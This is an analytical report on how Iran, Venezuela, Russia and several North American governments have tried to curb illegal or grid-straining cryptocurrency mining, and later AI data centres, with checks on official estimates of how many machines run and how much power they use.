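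The pace in 2026 was similar. The 18,360 machines found by about October came from 2,146 farms, fewer than nine per farm on average. Just 144 farms on industrial connections held 5,567 of the machines, or 30%. Inspectors would gain most by looking for more of these larger sites, although Allahdad admits that hidden farms are hard to identify in big industrial areas.

Tavanir analyses smart-meter data and the load on its feeders, but it relies mainly on informers. Allahdad told IRIB that over 70% of finds came from tip-offs. Officials appealed for tip-offs again in June 2026 (Combs, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*, 2026). The maximum reward in 2025 was 200 million tomans, about $2,300 (Iran International, *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage*, 2025). Sefidmou told ILNA that an informer receives 3 million tomans for each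 of the first ten machines, 2 million for each of the next ten and 1.5 million for each one after that.

The rewards paid so far look small for 70% of the finds. Tavanir has paid nearly 37 billion tomans in just over two years. Even at the lowest rate on the current scale, that would cover only about 25,000 machines, but 70% of the roughly 60,000 machines found since early 2025 is 42,000. Earlier rewards may have been lower, or the 70% may be a share of farms rather than machines.

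Under a penalty the energy ministry added from 26 August 2026, any premises where inspectors find a mining machine lose subsidised electricity for a year. A farmer caught hosting miners would pay 5,000 to 6,000 tomans per kWh for his own electricity instead of 21. This gives owners of farms and factories a good reason to refuse miners. The penalty matters less to a miner in an abandoned building who takes power from the street, and Allahdad says more than 95% of the mining farms found used unauthorised electricity.

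### Counts that may come from division

Officials have published several estimates of how many machines are running and how much power they use. Nobody can count hidden machines directly, but dividing each power figure by the number of machines can help check whether the estimates are plausible.

| Claim | Machines | Power | Power per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized in Tehran province | 1,465 | 3.36 MW | 2.3 kW |
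| Found in 2026 | 18,360 | 60 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Seized by early 2025 | 240,000 | 800 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Still running, early 2025 | 700,000 | 2,000 MW | 2.9 kW |
| Active nationwide | 427,000 | 1,400 MW | 3.3 kW |
| Stopped by the June 2025 outage | 900,000 | 2,400 MW | 2.7 kW |
| Found by late 2026 | 300,000 | 1,500 MW | 5.0 kW |

Akbar Hasan Beklou, head of the province's electricity distributor, reported the Tehran seizures and gave the estimate of 427,000, according to the Iranian news agency WANA. He also said that over 95% of the machines used unauthorised connections.

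Most of the results are plausible power draws for a single machine, but this does not confirm the totals. If an official estimated the missing power and divided it by about 3 kW to get the number of machines, the result per machine would always be plausible. The national counts of 700,000 and 900,000 seem to have been calculated this way, because both they and the power figures are round numbers. The Tehran count is different because inspectors had the machines in front of them.

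The 5 kW figure is too high for an average machine. Allahdad also told IRIB that illegal miners were using 1,500 to 2,000 MW, so he may have combined the number of machines already found with the power used by those still running.

Hashrate provides an independent check on the figures of 427,000 machines and 1,400 MW. Index.vn (2026), relaying Hashrate Index, puts Iran's hashrate at about 9 EH/s before US and Israeli strikes in early 2026. That is only 21 TH/s per machine, and 1,400 MW would mean 156 joules per trillion guesses. Old machines typically use 60 to 100 joules, so 9 EH/s would need only 540 to 900 MW.

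Some of the excess could come from cooling and from machines that mine other currencies. Hashrate Index may also have missed miners who disguise their location. Even so, the estimates of 2,000 MW or more are very hard to reconcile with 9 EH/s.

The strikes disrupted the power supply, and Hashrate Index's estimate of Iran's hashrate fell by 77%, to about 2 EH/s. Index.vn reports that 427,000 machines went offline, but that was the estimate for all the machines in the country, and some were still running. If the hashrate figures are roughly right, the war stopped more Iranian mining in one quarter than years of raids had. Tavanir later estimated that over 500,000 machines were active, so either mining recovered very quickly or one of the sources is far off.

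### The internet outage of June 2025

Iran's largest estimate of illegal mining came from an accidental experiment like Kazakhstan's. The government restricted the internet during the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. Tavanir said national electricity demand dropped by 2,400 MW during the outage and attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines losing their connection.

The grid operator could well have measured the drop in demand, because operators track load continuously, but the number of machines is inferred from that drop. Sefidmou put an average machine's consumption at 2 to 3.5 kW, so the same 2,400 MW could represent anywhere from about 690,000 to 1.2 million machines.

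The claim also conflicts with Tavanir's own estimate, given by Allahdad in the same article, that all mining used nearly 2,000 MW. If that estimate was right, stopping every miner in the country would still leave at least 400 MW of the drop unexplained.

A country at war has many other reasons to use less electricity:

- Shops, offices and factories close, and people leave cities under attack. Iran's communications minister told parliament that employment in the digital economy alone had fallen by 30% during the war (Iran International).
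- Strikes can damage power lines or cut off customers, which reduces the load without anyone choosing to use less.
- Milder weather reduces air conditioning. A drop of 2,400 MW is only about 3% of Iran's summer peak of over 70,000 MW.

The timing is also a problem, because electricity demand would have fallen from Wednesday to Friday even without a war. The Internet Society, which tracks shutdowns, dates the start of the disruption to 13 June and the near-total shutdown to 12:50 UTC on 18 June. Service partly returned early on 21 June and fully on 25 June. The near-total phase therefore ran from Wednesday afternoon to Saturday morning in Iran and covered the whole weekend. The government had also made Thursdays a day off that summer to save electricity, according to IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad.

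Hourly load data would help distinguish between these explanations. Miners would have gone offline within minutes on 18 June and come back as their connections were restored, whereas the effects of war would have begun on 13 June. Tavanir's claim, as reported, does not include this comparison.

Bitcoin's total hashrate can't settle the matter either, because 900,000 machines at 21 TH/s each would provide 19 EH/s, about 2% of the network, which is well within the daily noise. Some miners may not have stopped. In 2026 inspectors in Tehran seized 110 machines from a commercial unit that also had a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service (ILNA).

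### Blaming miners for blackouts

Mining probably worsens Iran's shortages, but its share is smaller than officials' statements often suggest. Allahdad blamed it for 15% to 20% of the power deficit in July 2025, and Sefidmou for 20% to 30% in 2026. Parliament's research centre warned in June 2026 that the summer deficit could reach 13,640 MW (Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026)). Even if miners used 2,000 MW, they would account for 15% of that deficit. The hashrate before the strikes implies that they used 540 to 900 MW, which would be 4% to 7%.

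Some claimed figures are much higher. Javan, a newspaper close to the Revolutionary Guards, put illegal mining at 3,750 MW in 2026 and called this 8% of household electricity use. That would mean households used about 47,000 MW on average, more than the roughly 41,000 MW that the whole country averaged in 2024.

The larger causes of Iran's power shortages predate mining. Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, then Tavanir's chief executive, said in 2025 that Iran's generating capacity had grown 13-fold since the 1979 revolution while consumption had grown 23-fold. He blamed prices that cover only a tenth of production costs. The war then damaged about 4,500 MW of power-station capacity, according to Allahdad, which is more than any official estimate of mining's power use.

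Officials have an interest in blaming miners rather than low tariffs or decades of underinvestment, for which the government is responsible. IranWire accuses ministers of using illegal mining, along with household consumption, to shift responsibility onto the public. High estimates also help Tavanir argue for tougher penalties. The estimates may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to counts of seized machines and outside data on hashrate.

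### Miners with protection

Reports that state bodies mine cryptocurrency, or protect those who do, have circulated since at least 2019. Iranian media found mining machines in mosques, which pay very low electricity rates. Iran International reports that activists and journalists alleged a "military entity" had set up the Rafsanjan farm with Chinese investors. They presumably meant the Revolutionary Guards, which have large business interests.

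The Middle East Forum's *How Iran's Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State* makes the more serious allegation that in 2021 the Guards used armed force to stop the energy ministry from closing an illegal farm, and that the intelligence ministry did not answer the energy ministry's request for help. The Forum is an American advocacy organisation hostile to the Iranian government, so the story needs confirmation from elsewhere. A member of parliament quoted by Javan also said many illegal miners had posted armed guards, though he did not link them to the state.

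IranWire reports that the 2025 budget exempted all Revolutionary Guards bases, many centres of the Basij militia and mosques from paying for electricity. A mining farm on such a site would have free power without stealing it, and Tavanir would have no unpaid bill to investigate. Mining there would therefore be profitable, but the exemption does not show that it takes place.

IranWire also quotes a mining activist who doubts that ordinary people could power and cool 700,000 machines. The seizures only partly support this argument. At the 2026 average of fewer than nine machines per farm, 700,000 machines would need more than 80,000 farms, while about 11 sites the size of Rafsanjan could use the same 2,000 MW. But inspectors have found thousands of small farms, so ordinary people clearly do mine. If official counts are too high, fewer large hidden sites are needed to account for the machines.

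Seizure records can't show how much protected mining exists, because inspectors may avoid protected sites. An average of nine machines per farm might mean that Iranian miners are mostly small, or that Tavanir catches only the small ones.

### Prison for repeat offenders

On 2 December 2026 Iran's parliament approved an article that would make it a crime to use electricity, gas or liquid fuel for mining without authorisation. According to the text published by IRIB, offenders would lose their machines, pay for the energy at the export price and compensate for any damage. A first offence would also bring a fine of two to four times the energy bill and a cut-off of three to six months. Repeat offenders would face prison, a fine of three to five times the energy bill, or both. The legislation had not completed the approval process when a deputy energy minister praised it to IRIB.

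Two provisions make evasion harder. If miners had no legal connection, courts would assume at least a year of use, based on the number of machines. Telecoms companies would have to give the energy and oil ministries data that helps identify miners. The article also protects owners from being cut off if they prove they knew nothing about the mining, whereas Malaysian landlords received bills for power their tenants had stolen.

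Whether the fines would deter miners depends on how many machines there are. If the export price is 5 cents per kWh, a 3 kW machine uses about $1,300 of electricity a year. The fine and the loss of the machine would together cost a first offender $5,100 to $7,700. Mining with stolen power would then become unprofitable once inspectors found 1.7% to 2.5% of machines a month. The 2026 rate is 0.6% if the country has 500,000 machines, which is too low, but nearly 3% if it has 100,000, which would be enough if courts collected the fines. Allahdad conceded that earlier fines had not deterred miners as much as he had hoped.

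### Venezuela's registry and the disconnection of 2024

Venezuela also began with licences. In September 2020 its cryptocurrency regulator, Sunacrip, required miners to join a national registry, obtain a licence and connect to a state-run mining pool. In principle this gave the government more control than Iran's had, because it could use the registry to identify miners and the pool to measure how much they mined. But electricity was almost free, so miners lost little by not registering.

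In March 2023 police arrested Joselit Ramírez, the head of the regulator, Sunacrip, in a corruption investigation into oil that the state company PDVSA had sold through cryptocurrency without receiving all the money. Oil minister Tareck El Aissami, a close ally of Ramírez, resigned days later, and police arrested him in April 2024. The government put Sunacrip under a new board to reorganise it. Miners reported that the authorities also shut down mining farms, including licensed ones.

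In May 2024 Venezuela's electricity ministry announced that it would disconnect all mining farms from the national grid to protect the supply to homes. Days earlier, authorities had seized about 2,000 machines in the city of Maracay. At 3 kW each, they would have drawn only about 6 MW.

The order's effect is largely unknown. The ministry does not appear to have published how many farms it disconnected or how much electricity it saved. Venezuela suffered a nationwide blackout on 30 August 2024, which the government blamed on sabotage. The grid was therefore still unreliable after the order, but that could be true whether or not the farms were off. A shutdown would not have been visible in Bitcoin's hashrate, because Venezuela's share of the network was too small.

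## Russia's bans by region and season

Russia legalised mining in November 2024 and two months later banned it only in regions short of electricity, whereas Venezuela ordered every mining farm off the grid. In parts of Siberia the ban at first applied only in winter, so farms could restart after a few months. The government replaced these seasonal bans with year-round ones after one or two winters.

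### Legal mining with regional bans

Under law 221-FZ, companies and sole traders can mine once they join a register kept by the Federal Tax Service. Other people can mine without registering as businesses if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, according to Interfax's *Russian government approves requirements for currency miners and mining infrastructure operators* (2024). That is enough to run two 3 kW machines continuously. A law that took effect in September 2026 keeps both rules, according to The Insider's *Госдума приняла закон о криптовалютах* (2026).

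The government sets the regional bans by decree. The first, No. 1869 of 23 December 2024, covered ten regions all year and parts of three more in winter. TASS's *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in 10 regions until 2031* reports that a government commission on the power industry can decide to change the list. The list has grown several times since the first decree.

| Area | When miners must stop | First day | Last day |
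|---|---|---|---|
| Dagestan, Ingushetia, Kabardino-Balkaria, Karachay-Cherkessia, North Ossetia and Chechnya | All year | 1 January 2025 | 15 March 2031 |
| Occupied parts of Ukraine's Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions | All year | 1 January 2025 | 15 March 2031 |
| Parts of Irkutsk region, Buryatia and Zabaykalsky Krai | 1 January to 15 March in 2025, then 15 November to 15 March | 1 January 2025 | Replaced by the next two bans |
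| Southern Irkutsk region | All year | 7 April 2025 | 2031 |
| Parts of Buryatia and Zabaykalsky Krai | All year | 1 April 2026 | 15 March 2031 |
| Moscow, Moscow Region and parts of Kursk region | All year | 15 August 2026 | 31 December 2032 |

The start dates match those in *С 15 августа запрет на майнинг начнет действовать еще в трех регионах* (2026), a report in the government newspaper Российская газета. The Moscow ban ends in 2031 according to that report, but in 2032 according to *Russia bans cryptocurrency mining in Moscow, Kursk* (Abay, 2026). The later date is more likely, because it matches a plan to add 4.7 GW to the capital region's power system by 2032.

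The regions have different problems. Dagestan has long blackouts and ageing equipment, while southern Siberia has cheap power that attracted large industrial farms. In Moscow Region, officials mainly wanted to reserve capacity for other users. The regional energy ministry said factories, housing and artificial intelligence took priority over mining, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *Запрет на майнинг в Подмосковье* (2026).

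### How many miners have registered

By March 2026 the register listed 1,489 miners: 609 companies and 880 sole traders. The tax service thought about 50,000 people and firms might be mining, which Vedomosti's *В России появится уголовная ответственность за незаконный майнинг* (2026) describes as a rough expert estimate. If that estimate is right, about 3% of miners were registered.

In the explanatory note to a bill on fines, members of parliament gave a much larger number, saying Russia had 197,000 mining farms at the end of 2025, 44% more than a year earlier. The telecoms company MTS had reported the same growth rate in December, so the count probably came from its EnergyTool service. EnergyTool analyses data from automated electricity meters, according to CNews' *За незаконный майнинг в России будут штрафовать на сумму до 10 миллионов* (2026). If the count did come from there, many of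 the 197,000 are suspicious patterns of electricity use that nobody has inspected, and some may not be mining farms.

Many of the farms that do exist may also be legal. In 2025 the energy ministry put Russian mining's electricity use at 16 billion kWh a year, an average load of about 1.8 GW. Divided among 197,000 farms, that is about 9 kW each, slightly above the 8.3 kW that a household could draw continuously within its limit. Large farms use much of the total, so a typical small farm would fall below the limit. But the ministry's figure may leave out hidden mining, since Hashrate Index ranked Russia above China in late 2025, when Chinese mining would have needed about 3 GW.

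The registered share is probably much higher when measured by electricity use than by number of miners, because large companies find it harder to hide. The registered share may now be falling. МирТесен's *Аналитики выявили снижение числа майнеров в реестре ФНС в 2026 году* reports that the consultancy Quattor Advisory found that the register shrank in 2026. Of the miners who left it between January and September, 65% did so by choice. Some may have closed because mining had become less profitable, while others may have kept mining unregistered.

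### Rules without penalties

For at least the first 15 months, the bans had no penalties of their own. When parliament debated fines in April 2026, Nikolai Shulginov, chair of the energy committee in the State Duma, the lower house, reminded members that the law still set no punishment for breaking the mining rules. His colleague Kaplan Panesh told NEWS.ru that without penalties the register, the household limit and the regional bans were only a formality.

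Officials therefore relied on laws against theft and tax evasion. The Moscow Region energy ministry advises residents who suspect a farm in their building to ask the management company to check the load and to tell the electricity companies about possible unmetered use. The electricity companies can sue for the cost of the power, often at the highest rate, and take the machines to cover the debt. Connecting to the grid without permission can bring up to five years in prison. Anyone who uses more than 6,000 kWh a month must register as a business and pay industrial rates. These measures work against stolen or underpriced electricity but do much less against a farm in a banned area that pays its full bill.

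Recent court cases also relied on older laws. A man in Ufa mined at his country house with an altered meter (Lenta.ru, 2026). In Krasnoyarsk region, a local politician's company disguised a mining farm in a forest as an apiary, and the authorities froze his property and his business partner's (CNews, *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку*, 2026). Neither place is on the list of areas where mining is banned. A pensioner near Yegoryevsk, in Moscow Region, received a two-year suspended sentence two months after the ban began there (Москва 24's *Пенсионер из Подмосковья получил 2 года условно за незаконный майнинг* (2026) gives the date as October), so investigators had probably opened the case before the ban.

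The Duma approved two sets of new penalties at first reading in 2026. The first bill, which it approved on 14 April, sets fines for mining in a banned region:

| Offender | First offence | Repeat offence |
|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 100,000–150,000 roubles | 1–1.5 million roubles |
| Official or sole trader | 300,000–800,000 roubles | 3–5 million roubles |
| Company | 1–2 million roubles | 5–10 million roubles |

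Courts could also confiscate machines and suspend a business for up to 90 days. For a large farm, these powers matter more than the fines. A fine of 2 million roubles is $26,000 at about 76 roubles to the dollar. A farm of 1,000 machines running at 140 TH/s each would have earned that in about six days in November 2026, before costs.

The second bill, which the Duma approved at first reading in May, would make unregistered mining a crime if it caused damage or brought in income of more than 3.5 million roubles. About 30 machines would earn that much in a year. Organised groups, and miners whose income or damage exceeded 13 million roubles, would face up to five years in prison. A miner below that level could avoid punishment by paying for the damage, though the state would still confiscate the income.

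Neither bill appears to have become law by late 2026. In November the Moscow Region energy ministry was still warning miners about tax charges and unauthorised connections rather than the new fines.

Dmitry Kirillov, a lawyer, criticized the bills, asking why existing criminal law could not already cover serious damage. In the April debate, Anton Tkachev of the New People party objected that registered miners could lose their business for 90 days over an accounting error. Kommersant's *Криптовалютчиков накажут рублем* (2026) reports that he also feared the state would use the register to identify whose property to take. Registration had already carried a risk in Kazakhstan, where declared farms could be the first to lose power.

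### How much power the bans freed

Irkutsk's governor, Igor Kobzev, said that the first winter ban freed 320 MW, enough for about 107,000 machines of 3 kW each. *Irkutsk Bans Cryptocurrency Mining in Region's South Until 2031* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports his estimate that this would save the region 146 billion roubles on new power stations. Moscow Region's government says its 2026 ban freed 500 MW.

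The Irkutsk figure is plausible but leaves much of the region's mining unaccounted for. Interfax (2025) cites a newspaper report that large mining centres in the south of the region used up to 650 MW, about twice what Kobzev said the ban had freed. Some centres may have kept running through the winter, or 650 MW may be a peak they seldom reached. Kobzev had asked for the longer ban, so he had reason to present the first one as a success, but he could also have used a poor result to argue for tougher rules.

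The 500 MW in Moscow Region is harder to believe as a fall in actual consumption, because it would equal more than a quarter of the energy ministry's estimate for mining in the whole country. The regional ministry has argued that it would be wrong to use new capacity to connect mining farms, so the 500 MW may include farms that had applied for a connection and never opened. Refusing those applications protects future supply without shutting down any machines.

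MTS's estimates are the closest thing to an independent check. CNews' *Аналитика МТС* (2026) reports the company's figures for how the number of farms changed between 31 July and 30 September 2026, a period that includes the first six weeks of the Moscow ban.

| Area | Change in number of farms | Ban in force by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | +8% | In some regions |
| Krasnodar Krai | +63% | No |
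| Irkutsk region | +27% | In the south |
| Krasnoyarsk Krai | +22% | No |
| Moscow | +11% | Yes |
| Moscow Region | +6% | Yes |

These counts do not disprove the official figures, because a farm can be one machine in a flat or thousands in a warehouse. If a ban closed one 50 MW site while 20 people started mining at home, the number of farms would rise even though power use had fallen sharply. Irkutsk's new farms may also be in the north of the region, where mining is still legal. But the increases in Moscow and Moscow Region would be unlikely if small miners had obeyed the ban, unless MTS became better at detecting them.

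Losses from electricity theft also rose. Igor Igoshin, a member of parliament, said the national grid company, Rosseti, put the damage from illegal miners at 4.7 billion roubles in 2025, more than in the previous five years combined. Better detection could explain part of that increase too, but it came in the first year of the bans, when a fall would have been the best sign that they were working.

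### Moving, hiding or waiting

Some miners seem to have moved to regions that still allowed mining. The clearest sign is the increase in Krasnodar, and a product manager at MTS spoke of a whole industry moving from one district to another within a month. However, MTS counts farms and doesn't track whether machines moved between regions, so new local miners could also explain the increase.

According to the report Interfax relays, big mining centres in southern Irkutsk were stuck because they would struggle to get grid connections in other regions. A small miner can move a few machines by car, but a 50 MW site needs a substation wherever it goes. Chinese miners had the same trouble finding places to plug in their machines in 2021.

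Cryptonewz's *Russia’s Irkutsk ‘Could Impose Year-round Crypto Mining Ban from April 1’* reports that many miners waited out the seasonal ban in the region because they expected to mine freely in the warmer months. Staying made sense if the government kept to its timetable, since moving a large farm for a four-month stop would cost far more than leaving it idle.

### Stopping every winter

A full seasonal stop, from 15 November to 15 March, lasts 121 days, or a third of the year. It gives owners months of notice, unlike Kazakhstan's emergency cut-off, so they can plan maintenance, staff leave and loans around it. They also keep their machines and buildings, so they have less reason to hide than owners who face a permanent ban.

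The cost of a seasonal ban to a miner depends mainly on the price of electricity. A 3 kW machine earned $4.26 a day in November 2026, so a 121-day stop at that rate would cost its owner $515 in revenue. At 4.5 cents per kWh, the owner would save $392 on electricity and lose $123 overall. At half that price, the owner would save $196 and lose $319. Seasonal bans therefore cost miners most in places with cheap power, such as Irkutsk, where miners also tend to gather. Owners must still cover rent, wages and loan payments through the winter, and their machines keep ageing. Even without those costs, an owner who can run a machine for only two-thirds of the year needs 50% longer to earn back its price.

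Officials could have used the seasonal shutdowns to measure how much electricity mining used. If load fell on 15 November and rose by a similar amount on 16 March at the same substations, mining would be the likely cause. They could repeat the test every year and identify sites that never switched off. Kobzev gave a single total, and neither he nor the energy ministry appears to have published such a comparison.

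Unlike a permanent closure, a seasonal shutdown frees a miner's grid capacity only until spring, when the miner will need it again. The power company therefore can't promise that capacity to a new factory or housing estate. This is probably why, in 2025, Kobzev proposed a way to take grid capacity from disconnected miners, with compensation, and give it to projects that the region considered more important.

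The government soon replaced seasonal bans with year-round ones. Southern Irkutsk had one winter stop, which ended on 15 March 2025, and miners could restart for 22 days before the year-round ban began on 7 April. In Buryatia and Zabaykalsky Krai, the second winter stop ended on 15 March 2026 (www1.ru, 2026), and the year-round ban began on 1 April, after a gap of 16 days. It covered the same areas as the winter ban, which were the 19 districts and one city in Buryatia and the 31 areas in Zabaykalsky Krai listed in ForkLog's *Buryatia and Zabaykalsky Krai Ban Bitcoin Mining for Five Years*.

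Miners in these two regions were warned in May 2025, when energy minister Sergey Tsivilyov said that a year-round ban would follow the temporary one, according to TASS's *Buryatia, Trans-Baikal Region to set year-round mining ban*. In southern Irkutsk, news of Kobzev's request came out only a week before the decree. Owners there who had obeyed the winter ban and kept their machines in place had less time to find another site than those who had left at the start.

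That history gives operators less reason to believe that a future seasonal ban in Russia will stay seasonal. A temporary stop is easier to enforce when operators expect to restart, because cheating would risk their future business. If they expect the stop to become permanent, they have more reason to spend the idle months moving or setting up in hidden sites.

Officials wanted year-round bans because, they said, the winter stop did too little to relieve local grids. Power companies in Buryatia and Zabaykalsky Krai welcomed the longer ban amid reports of a 3,000 MW shortage. Miners said the longer ban left them "vulnerable", according to DL News' *Bitcoin mining ban welcomed by power-depleted Russian regions*.

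The boundaries have also raised suspicion. Southern Irkutsk's ban covers 21 districts and eight cities but leaves out Bratsk. The city has a large hydroelectric power station, which is a good practical reason to allow mining there. However, Dossier Center, an investigative group funded by the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had linked a mining data centre in Bratsk to a member of parliament, Andrey Lugovoi. One of its sources said the centre received discounted electricity at other customers' expense.

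In September 2026, Russia's competition authority proposed a law that would bar companies running mining sites from also generating or transmitting electricity. RuNews24.ru's *Конец нелегальному майнингу* (2026) describes the aim as closing a loophole through which miners passed their costs on to ordinary customers. Separate ownership could also help enforcement, because a power company that owns a mining farm has little reason to disconnect it.

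## Moratoria in New York, Québec and British Columbia

Governments in New York State, Québec and British Columbia have mostly let existing mining farms keep running and refused to let new ones open, whereas Russia's first regional bans gave working farms nine days to stop. The North American governments used their existing powers over land use, air pollution and electricity supply. In 2026 officials in New York and Texas began using similar powers on AI data centres.

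### Plattsburgh's 18-month stop

Plattsburgh, a small city near New York's border with Canada, runs its own electricity company, which buys a fixed allotment of cheap hydropower. The low price attracted miners, and the largest of them, Coinmint, used about a tenth of the allotment in early 2018. When the city went over its allotment that winter, it had to buy extra electricity at market prices and spread the cost across all its customers. Some households reported monthly bills $100 or more above normal.

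On 15 March 2018, about two months after the high bills began, the city council stopped new commercial mining for 18 months. It acted under its ordinary power to pause development while it wrote new rules. Coinmint and the other existing miners could continue.

On the same day, the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, let city-owned electricity companies charge more to customers who drew over 300 kW and used more than 250 kWh a year per square foot of floor. A 3 kW mining machine uses about 26,000 kWh a year, so a mining farm would need about 105 square feet per machine to stay under the square-foot limit. Very few ordinary businesses use that much electricity per square foot, so the rule was a simple way to single out miners.

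The council lifted the stop in early 2019, several months ahead of schedule, after it had adopted rules on the farms' noise and heat.

### New York's fossil-fuel law and the Greenidge plant

New York State's moratorium took much longer to enact and covered much less. The first version, which lawmakers introduced in May 2021, would have stopped all large mining farms for three years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower version on 22 November 2022.

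For two years, until it lapsed in November 2024, New York's law barred the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing new air permits to power stations that burned fossil fuel and supplied a mining farm directly. DEC also could not renew a permit if the plant would use more electricity for mining. The law did not apply to farms that bought power from the grid or ran on hydropower, or to plants that had applied for a permit before Governor Hochul signed it.

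The law therefore exempted Greenidge Generation's power station, which had done most to prompt it. The 106 MW gas-fired plant is on Seneca Lake, in the west of the state, and the company uses much of its output to mine bitcoin. Greenidge had applied to renew the plant's air permit in March 2021. DEC refused the renewal in June 2022 under the state's 2019 climate act, because the plant's emissions were inconsistent with New York's limits on greenhouse gases.

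Greenidge kept operating after the refusal because New York lets a company that applies for renewal on time use its old permit until the state makes a final decision. Greenidge appealed within DEC and lost in May 2024, which left it until September to shut down. It then sued, and a judge let the plant run while he considered the case. In November 2024 he agreed that DEC could use the climate act to refuse a permit, but he annulled this refusal and sent the application back to DEC. A year later, the company and DEC announced a settlement that would give the plant a new permit with lower emission limits.

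By then, Greenidge had kept running for more than three years after the refusal, while the warehouse in Heishui shut down about a day after Sichuan's notice.

### A capped block of power in Québec

Québec's government-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, sold some of the cheapest electricity in North America and received requests from miners for thousands of megawatts. In June 2018 it stopped processing new requests and asked the provincial energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, for special rules. The next month the Régie approved a temporary rate of 15 Canadian cents per kWh, about three times what large customers normally paid, for any mining that Hydro-Québec had not authorised.

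The Régie issued lasting rules in April 2019, ten months after the freeze began. They limited mining to 668 MW:

- Hydro-Québec's existing mining customers kept 158 MW.
- Customers of city-owned electricity companies kept 210 MW.
- New projects could compete for a block of 300 MW by showing what jobs and investment they would bring.

Miners in Québec also had to accept interruptions of up to 300 hours a year (3.4% of the year), when demand for heating is highest. Russia's full winter stop lasts a third of the year, so Québec's rule requires far less downtime from miners while still relieving the grid when it is under the most strain.

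The tender allocated only about a tenth of the new block. In November 2022 Hydro-Québec asked the Régie to release it from having to offer the remaining 270 MW to miners, because it now expected to need the power for other customers. This was an easy way to reduce mining's share because nobody had a contract for that electricity.

### British Columbia's pause and the Conifex case

British Columbia's utility, BC Hydro, normally has to supply anyone who asks and pays. In December 2022 the provincial cabinet used its powers under the Utilities Commission Act to suspend that duty for new mining projects for 18 months. The order took effect within days. It stopped 21 projects that had asked for 1,403 MW, while 13 others that were running or nearly connected kept their 273 MW. Manitoba had begun its own 18-month pause a month earlier.

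Conifex Timber, a forestry company, had planned two of the suspended projects. The two sites would have used 2.5 million MWh a year, a continuous load of about 285 MW. Conifex took the province to court, arguing that the order discriminated unfairly against miners. In February 2024 the British Columbia Supreme Court dismissed the case, finding that the cabinet could reasonably decide to save electricity for other uses. Conifex lost its appeal in 2025.

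The Conifex and Greenidge cases involved different laws, so they are not direct opposites. But Conifex was still waiting for a connection and lost, while Greenidge had a running plant and could keep operating it throughout the dispute. A government can refuse to connect a new site with immediate effect, but it may have to wait years to close a working one, even if it eventually wins in court.

British Columbia extended the pause, and in 2024 the legislature explicitly empowered the cabinet to regulate miners' electricity supply. On 20 October 2025 the government announced it would permanently ban new mining connections to BC Hydro's grid. According to CoinDesk's *British Columbia to Permanently Ban New Crypto Mining Projects From Grid* (2025), the government argued that mining uses a lot of electricity but creates few local jobs and little tax revenue.

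The same announcement capped the electricity available to AI and other data centres, which would have to compete for it from January 2026. Québec had offered miners roughly the same arrangement in 2019.

### New York's stop on large data centres

New York's government turned its attention to AI data centres in 2026. By May, requests to connect data centres to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 GW, of which more than 8 GW had arrived in 2025, according to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* (2026). On 4 June the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

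Hochul said in May that she didn't want an outright moratorium, but on 14 July she imposed one through Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide stop on data centres. Her order was milder than the legislature's bill (WXXI News, *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026). It covers sites that can use at least 50 MW, while the bill would start at 20 MW and require data centres to generate their own power, partly from renewable sources.

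The order requires DEC to hold any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a large data centre, unless DEC had already judged the application complete. CBS News's *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* describes this as a pause on construction, though the order applies to permit applications. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that local governments can still issue their own permits. Existing data centres can keep running; Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) counts 148 in New York.

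A company could avoid the order by building 49 MW sites in different towns, but not by splitting a 100 MW campus into three neighbouring parts, because the order counts buildings on the same or adjoining sites together. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for research, manufacturing, education or medical care. The research exemption lists quantum computing and biomedicine as examples, but a company might try to argue that a site for training new AI models also qualifies.

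It's unclear whether a large mining farm would count as a data centre. The order describes covered sites as providing data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, and a Bitcoin mining farm provides none of these.

Hochul expects the moratorium to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. It ends when the Department of Public Service completes a study of data centres' effects on electricity, water, air and noise. The governor had 30 pending applications in mind when she announced the moratorium. It probably affects a 500 MW data centre project in Genesee County, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

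In July the trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Meta and OpenAI, warned that a 12-month stop was far too long and would send investment to other states. But by October its president, Julie Samuels, was calling Hochul's approach "pretty moderate" and supporting it over the bill. As of 23 November 2026 Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She had until the end of the year to decide.

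The order took effect on the day she signed it, while the bill was still waiting more than five months after it passed. A governor can act this quickly because state agencies answer to her, and a later governor could withdraw the order just as quickly for the same reason.

### Texas pauses and partly restarts

Texas had a far longer queue, with an estimated 474 GW of connection requests to its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). That is several times the state's record peak demand. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reports that Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data centre in the queue, and that ERCOT delayed Batch Zero, its first review of large projects as a group.

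Abbott issued that directive on 3 August 2026. On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete (National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026)). As in New York, neither step shut down a site that was already operating.

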